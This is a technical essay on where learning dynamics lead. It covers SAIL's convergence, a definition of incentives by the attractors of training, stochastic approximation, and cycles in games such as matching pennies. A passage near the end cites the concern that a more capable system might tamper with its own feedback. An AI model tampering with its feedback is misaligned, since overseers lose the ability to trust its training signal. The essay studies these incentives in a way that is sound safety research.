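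Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, analyse an online method called SAIL (Self-Improving Alignment). It maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_0(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_0(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model at the start, $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The expression inside $\sigma$ is the model's implied preference for $y_w$, and $\sigma$ turns it into a probability.

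The current model draws both answers, so $\theta$ affects the data as well as the loss, and the full gradient includes a term for how $\theta$ changes the data distribution. A model can raise $J$ by ranking its pairs better, or by producing pairs that it already ranks correctly and confidently. A standard tool for proving that policy gradients reach the global optimum fails here because it assumes that the reward doesn't depend on the policy.

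For general differentiable policies that meet standard technical conditions, the analysis guarantees only that training reaches a nearly stationary point, after a number of samples proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$.

Stronger results require two assumptions. The first is that the policy is a softmax over fixed features, as if developers trained only the model's last layer. The second is that every direction in parameter space changes the policy's probabilities by at least some minimum amount, which rules out the nearly deterministic policies where gradients vanish. Even then, the plain objective is provably well behaved only within a distance $B$ of the starting model, where $\beta B < 0.174$. With features of length at most 1, the expression inside $\sigma$ then stays below 0.348, and $\sigma(0.348)$ is about 0.59, so the guarantee covers only models whose implied preference between any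 two answers is weaker than about 59 to 41.

The paper extends it by adding a penalty $\gamma D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference such as the starting model. If $\gamma$ is large enough, the penalised objective has a single maximum within a bounded set of parameters, and training converges to it from any starting point in that set. The number of samples needed grows only slightly faster than $1/\varepsilon$. In experiments on simulated robots and language models, the penalised version did better than plain SAIL.

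This penalty has its two distributions in the opposite order from the penalty in the coverage-collapse theorem, which changes its effect on rare answers. With one softmax parameter per answer, its push on answer $y$ is $\gamma\,(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) - \pi_\theta(y))$. When the model has almost stopped giving answer $y$, the push is close to $\gamma\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ rather than zero, so the penalty can bring the answer back.

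The penalty changes the policy that training converges to. Suppose that, for a single question, the best answer earns a reward of 1, all others earn 0, and the reference gives the best answer one time in six. At $\gamma = 0.1$, training settles at a probability of 92% for the best answer instead of approaching 100%. SAIL's convergence guarantee likewise concerns the maximum of the penalised objective, and a penalty large enough for the proof to apply may keep the model well short of the best policy under the original objective.

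Without the penalty, SAIL could also have a coverage problem. Huang and colleagues warn that a closely related online method is prone to coverage collapse, though they have not proved this for SAIL itself. Like SAIL's plain objective, that method compares the model's own answers and keeps the original model as its reference.

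## Defining an incentive by where training leads

Training with random rewards took the OLMo-2 runs to very different levels of accuracy. Such training does not lead to a single policy, but we can still ask how often it leads to each kind. We can ask the same about the road with two hills and the two cooperating agents, where the outcome depends on the starting point.

### A definition in terms of attractors

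The question has a definite answer once we fix an update field, a way of collecting data and a probability distribution $\rho$ over starting points. Training then pushes toward a behaviour $B$ to the extent that runs end in attractors that show it:

$$\text{push}(B) = \sum_A \Pr_{\theta_0 \sim \rho}(\text{the run ends in } A)\; b(A)$$

The sum is over all attractors $A$, and $b(A)$ is the share of time that the policies in $A$ show the behaviour. If the two cooperating agents start with uniformly random policies, the push toward always picking b is 2/9 and toward always picking a is 7/9.

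The starting point includes everything that training carries from one step to the next. For a Q-learner, this includes its value estimates. For population-based training (PBT), it includes the parameters and hyperparameters of the whole population. A single REINFORCE learner and a population of them therefore have different update fields, and training can push them toward different behaviours even when the rewards are the same.

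An attractor has to draw in nearby policies, so a behaviour that training only leaves unchanged is not an attractor. When rewards are set by coin toss and there is no clipping, every policy is stationary and none attracts its neighbours. By this definition, such training does not push a policy toward any behaviour, although noise still moves individual runs.

Uesato and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which an algorithm incentivises a policy if training converges to it with probability one. Shares extend this idea to problems with several attractors. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025) make a similar proposal for game theory in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, where they treat the meaning of a game as a function that turns a distribution over the players' starting strategies into a distribution over the attractors of learning.

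To measure the push, one can train from many random starting points and find the share of runs that end at each outcome. With 100 runs, the standard error of each share is at most 5 percentage points, though few teams could afford 100 runs of a large model. *Swim till You Sink* (Hakim, Milionis and colleagues, 2024) estimates such shares for fairly large games by sampling starting strategies and simulating noisy learning. Its method can compute the shares without simulation when every player starts with a definite action.

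Finding the attractors by analysis alone is hard even for small games. One tool is the *preference graph*, whose nodes are the possible combinations of actions. An arrow leads from one combination to another if a single player could gain by making that switch. A *sink equilibrium* is a set of nodes that no arrow leaves and in which every node can be reached from every other by following arrows. In the cooperating agents' game, (a,a) and (b,b) each form one. Every attractor of the replicator dynamic contains at least one sink equilibrium, and researchers had conjectured that each contains exactly one. Biggar and Papadimitriou disproved this with counterexamples, including a two-player game with two sink equilibria but only one attractor.

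### Optimal policies, and sufficient training

*Agent Incentives* defines an incentive by what all optimal policies have in common. This requires an objective, whereas the limit-based definition requires a learning algorithm instead. The limit-based definition therefore still applies to the common discounted update, which may not follow any objective. The two definitions agree if training has a single attractor and it is the only optimal policy, but they disagree about the seller who retrains on current sales. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that algorithms that all find an optimal policy in ordinary decision problems can reach different limits when the executed action may differ from the chosen one.

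The essay *Partial Agency* describes learners like the seller as maximising through one channel and ignoring another. Its example is a game in which the other players know an agent's strategy, so the agent's payoff depends on both its own actions and how the others respond to that strategy. A Nash equilibrium accounts only for the effect of the agent's own actions, so finding one means solving for a fixed point instead of a maximum.

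The limit-based definition stretches the ordinary meaning of "incentive". In the worst-policy example, training always ends with an agent that gets the lowest possible reward, and few people would say the agent had an incentive to do so. Krueger and colleagues keep the ordinary meaning by saying an incentive is present only if the behaviour would improve performance. It seems best to ask separately whether a behaviour improves performance and whether training leads to it.

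Krueger and colleagues' condition for a *revealed* incentive is closer to the limit-based definition, but it assumes the learner has enough capacity and training. Enough capacity removes some effects that the limit-based definition includes, such as the worst-policy result, which depends on two decisions sharing a parameter. Krueger and colleagues are asking about an algorithm in general, while the limit-based definition describes one particular set-up, including that set-up's limitations.

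Their condition also doesn't specify which starting points to consider. For example, whether myopic Q-learning reveals the incentive to cooperate depends on whether starting points with an artificial memory are included. The limit-based definition gives a separate number for each distribution of starting points.

### From noisy steps to a smooth flow

The definition refers to attractors of the expected update, but a real run follows noisy updates. A branch of mathematics called stochastic approximation connects the two. It studies rules of the form

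$$\theta_{n+1} = \theta_n + a_n\,\big(F(\theta_n) + \text{noise}_n\big)$$

where $F$ is the update field, $a_n$ is the step size and the noise averages to zero given everything that has happened so far. Robbins and Monro began this work in 1951. Ljung (1977) and Kushner and Clark (1978) then introduced the *ordinary differential equation method*, which compares the run with the smooth flow

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = F(\theta)$$

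The comparison treats a step of size $a_n$ as $a_n$ units of time. The run is then a noisy version of Euler's method, which solves a differential equation by taking many short straight steps (*The ODE Method for Asymptotic Statistics in Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning*, 2021).

Borkar (2026), in *Stochastic approximation in non-markovian environments revisited*, states the usual conditions on the steps:

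$$\sum_n a_n = \infty \qquad\qquad \sum_n a_n^2 < \infty$$

The first condition gives the run unlimited time, so it cannot stop before reaching its destination. The second limits the noise. If each update has a noise variance of at most $\sigma^2$, the noise from step $n$ onward adds a variance of at most $\sigma^2(a_n^2 + a_{n+1}^2 + \dots)$. This bound goes to zero as $n$ grows, so the run follows the flow more and more closely.

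The self-fulfilling forecast from earlier shows both conditions at work. The event has probability $0.2 + 0.6p$ after a forecast of $p$, and each outcome moves the forecast a fraction $a_n$ of the way toward 1 or 0. The flow is $dp/dt = -0.4\,(p - 0.5)$, so the distance from 0.5 shrinks like $e^{-0.4t}$. Here is what happens with three choices of step size, starting from 0.9:

| Step size | Sum of steps | Sum of squares | Result |
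|---|---|---|---|
| $1/n$ | Infinite | Finite | The forecast converges to 0.5 |
| $1/n^2$ | Finite | Finite | The average forecast gets no further than 0.68 |
| 0.01 | Infinite | Infinite | The forecast keeps fluctuating around 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.06 |

With steps of $1/n$, the elapsed time after $k$ outcomes is about $\ln k$, so the expected distance from 0.5 shrinks like $e^{-0.4\ln k} = k^{-0.4}$. This is the slow rate given earlier for a forecaster who publishes the average of past outcomes.

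When the data depend on the parameters, the flow uses the data that the current parameters produce. Borkar points out that the average of the gradients over such data is generally not the gradient of the average, and that researchers often overlook this. The two differ by the distribution term. Methods that estimate a slope by comparing results at slightly different parameters do follow the gradient of the average.

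### Why a run may never settle

Benaim (1996), in *A Dynamical System Approach to Stochastic Approximations*, showed where a run can end up for any smooth enough update field. If the parameters stay bounded, the points that the run keeps coming back to form a connected set that the flow never leaves. The set is also *chain-recurrent*, which means that one can start at any point in it and return there by following the flow and making occasional jumps, however small the jumps have to be.

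If $F$ is the gradient of an objective, the objective rises along the flow everywhere except at stationary points, and tiny jumps cannot undo the rise, so only the stationary points are chain-recurrent. If they are isolated, the run converges to one of them. If $F$ is not the gradient of any objective, the flow can return to where it started, so the run can end in a cycle.

Noise can keep a run moving even when every path of the smooth flow comes to rest. In one of Benaim's examples, the flow moves around a circle in one direction and stops at two points. It approaches each point from one side and moves away from it on the other. Tiny disturbances, even ones that fade to zero, can push a run past both points again and again.

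These results don't apply directly to softmax parameters that grow without bound, but one can often describe the run by its action probabilities, which stay between 0 and 1. The theorem also assumes that the update field is continuous, and an $\epsilon$-greedy Q-learner's field is discontinuous where its two actions are tied. *Stochastic approximations of set-valued dynamical systems* (2009) extends the theory to fields that allow several directions at one point, and gives conditions under which a noisy run reaches a given attractor with positive probability. Since runs from one starting point can reach different attractors, the definition counts runs as well as starting points.

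### Matching pennies

Two players each show heads or tails. The first wins 1 from the second if the coins match and pays 1 if they differ. Let $u$ and $v$ be the two players' probabilities of heads, each minus 1/2. The first player's expected payoff is $4uv$ and the second's is $-4uv$. If both follow their own gradients, the flow is

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 4v \qquad\qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = -4u$$

When the first player favours heads, the second moves toward tails. The first then moves toward tails, the second moves back toward heads, and so on. The squared distance from the centre, $u^2 + v^2$, changes at the rate $8uv - 8uv = 0$, so the policies circle the centre. The only stationary point is the centre, where both players show heads half the time.

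Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2013), in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, prove that the average payoffs over each lap equal the payoffs at the centre, even though the policies never reach it. They also show that, with two players and two actions each, such cycles occur only if the players' slopes respond in opposite ways to changes in each other's policies. Here the first player's slope rises when the second shows heads more often, while the second player's slope falls when the first shows heads more often. The two cooperating agents cannot cycle, because a shared payoff makes both slopes respond in the same way. *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (2018) notes that cycles can appear in games that are not *potential games*, which are games where a single function describes every player's gains.

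Updates take finite steps, and each step of size $a$ multiplies the squared distance from the centre by $1 + 16a^2$. With a constant step size of 0.01, a lap takes about 157 steps and the distance doubles about every 870 steps, until a player's probability reaches 0 or 1. If the step sizes shrink fast enough that their squares have a finite sum, the total growth is finite and the run settles on a circle whose size depends on the starting point. The *extra-gradient* method computes the gradient at the point where an ordinary step would land. With small steps, this multiplies the squared distance by slightly less than 1, so the players spiral in to the centre.

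A small change in the update can alter the outcome like this because no circle attracts its neighbours. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, show that a slight change to the payoffs creates a cycle that does. One player chooses $x$ to minimise, and the other chooses $y$ to maximise,

$$xy + \varepsilon\left(\frac{y^2}{2} - \frac{y^4}{4}\right)$$

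For small $\varepsilon$, the extra term pushes the players outward on small circles and inward on large ones, and the two effects balance near a radius of $\sqrt{4/3} \approx 1.15$. The only stationary point is the centre, which now repels runs, and the extra-gradient method also ends up on the cycle near this radius. If every run ends on the cycle, the push toward "$y$ above 1" is about 1/6, because $y$ is above 1 for about a sixth of each lap.

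Hsieh and colleagues do not know whether such cycles occur when people train large networks against each other. Changing the learning rates does not necessarily remove a cycle. In *Convergence Analysis of Gradient-Based Learning with Non-Uniform Learning Rates* (2019), two players with softmax policies learn matching pennies at different rates. The difference in rates stretches their paths in the direction of the faster player but does not move the stationary point.

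### Runs that stop early

A weakness of the definition is that no real run lasts forever. In the hall with the button, softmax training sometimes needs more than $10^{45}$ steps before it begins to move toward the best policy. In those cases, the limit of training is useless for predicting what a real agent will do.

Uesato and colleagues consider the limit of training, but they also analyse unfinished training through *update incentives*, the direction in which each expected step moves the policy. These incentives are aligned if no expected step lowers the expected approval in any state. They prove that decoupled approval has aligned update incentives when a single parameter mixes two fixed policies. They cannot prove that neural networks converge to the best policy, because the objective is usually not concave.

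The direction of a step can be misleading: in the three-action example, the best action became less likely before it came to dominate. A better remedy is to replace "ends in an attractor that shows the behaviour" with "shows the behaviour after $T$ steps", where $T$ is the planned length of training. A thousand steps of size 0.001 cover about as much of the smooth flow as a hundred steps of size 0.01, so a result for one schedule roughly predicts the result for another. The drawback is that the answer now depends on $T$.

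### Starting points, parameters and step sizes

Where training leads depends on choices that can look like technical details. For the two cooperating agents, the share of runs that end at the worse policy changes when training adjusts softmax parameters instead of adjusting the probabilities directly. Someone who thinks of an incentive as a property of the task may find this dependence unacceptable.

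The trained agents differ, so a definition that assigned both the same incentive would be wrong about at least one of them. The definition makes these choices explicit so researchers can vary them. A behaviour that appears from every plausible start is a safer prediction than one that appears from 30% of starts. If the share of starts that lead to a behaviour changes a lot when these choices vary, designers also learn that they can influence the outcome by choosing a different start.

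Early data can have a lasting effect too. Borkar considers environments that can fall into one of several long-run patterns. The run then follows the flow for whichever pattern the environment falls into, so two runs with the same initial parameters can have different limits.

Step size raises a harder problem, because practitioners often keep it constant and the run then never quite converges. *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case for training that minimises a loss. In the long run, training spends nearly all its time near stationary points, and its time near each group of them is roughly proportional to $e^{-E/\eta}$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $E$ is an "energy" that depends on both the loss and the noise. If two groups differ in energy by 0.05, training spends about 150 times as long near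 the lower one at a step size of 0.01, but less than three times as long at 0.05. The group with the lowest energy need not contain the best policy.

Over a long enough time, the starting point would stop mattering, and one could define the push by the share of time spent in each basin instead of the share of runs that end there. But with small steps, moves between basins are extremely rare, so the starting point still determines where a run of ordinary length ends up. The analysis also assumes that the loss grows in every direction far from the origin and that the noise never vanishes, and a softmax policy near a corner violates both assumptions.

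### Missing data and new situations

A zero gradient can mean that a choice makes no difference, or that the agent has no data about it. The agent that always goes left, for example, has no data about pressing the button.

If we nudge the trained policy so that the agent goes right slightly more often, further training reverses the change, but if we make the agent slightly more likely to press the button, further training has almost no effect on that probability. So no single one of these policies is strictly an attractor. Looking at the two behaviours separately is more informative, because training pushes the agent toward going left but does not determine whether it would press the button.

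Changing how training collects data can show whether the zero gradient reflects missing data. When some episodes start in the room, the gradient for pressing the button is no longer zero, as it would be if pressing made no difference. The definition therefore has to specify how training collects data. However, the test only works for situations that someone has thought to include.

Situations that first arise after training are harder to deal with. Uesato and colleagues set aside questions of exploration and generalisation when they define incentives by limits. If an agent has separate parameters for each state, training does not change its behaviour in states it never visited. Training a neural network also changes behaviour in unvisited states, in ways that are not obvious from the update field on the training data.

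The definition can still cover such behaviour, because the final parameters determine what the policy does in every situation. Researchers can put each trained agent in the new situation and count how many show the behaviour. They then measure the push rather than derive it, and only for the situations they try. The optimal-policy definition has the same gap, because every choice is equally optimal in a situation that has probability zero in the model.

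### What a stronger search might find

The best argument for analysing optimal policies is that it can be done before anyone has chosen a training method. For example, Everitt and colleagues consider a university that predicts applicants' grades. Race affects which high school an applicant attends, and the school affects the grade. They can tell from a diagram of these influences that an accurate predictor that knows the applicant's high school may have an incentive to respond to race, whatever algorithm the university uses.

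An optimal policy can also indicate risks from future systems. Uesato and colleagues note that current systems may fail to tamper with their feedback only because they are not capable enough, and that the same incentives could lead a more capable system to do it. The PBT results support this concern, since someone who looked only at the limit of the single REINFORCE learner would have concluded there was nothing to worry about.

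The warning depends on choosing the right objective. Defecting is the best policy for the REINFORCE learner's own myopic objective, so only an analyst who also considered long-run reward would have foreseen the cooperation under PBT. Looking at optimal policies also misses some failures, because training can end in a policy that is bad by every measure.

Before a team chooses an algorithm, it should examine the optimal policies for every score it might later use to train or select its systems. Once it has chosen one, repeated training runs are better evidence of what that algorithm will produce. The team would have to repeat those runs after changing how it collects data or adding a step that copies the best performers, because either change can alter the attractors.
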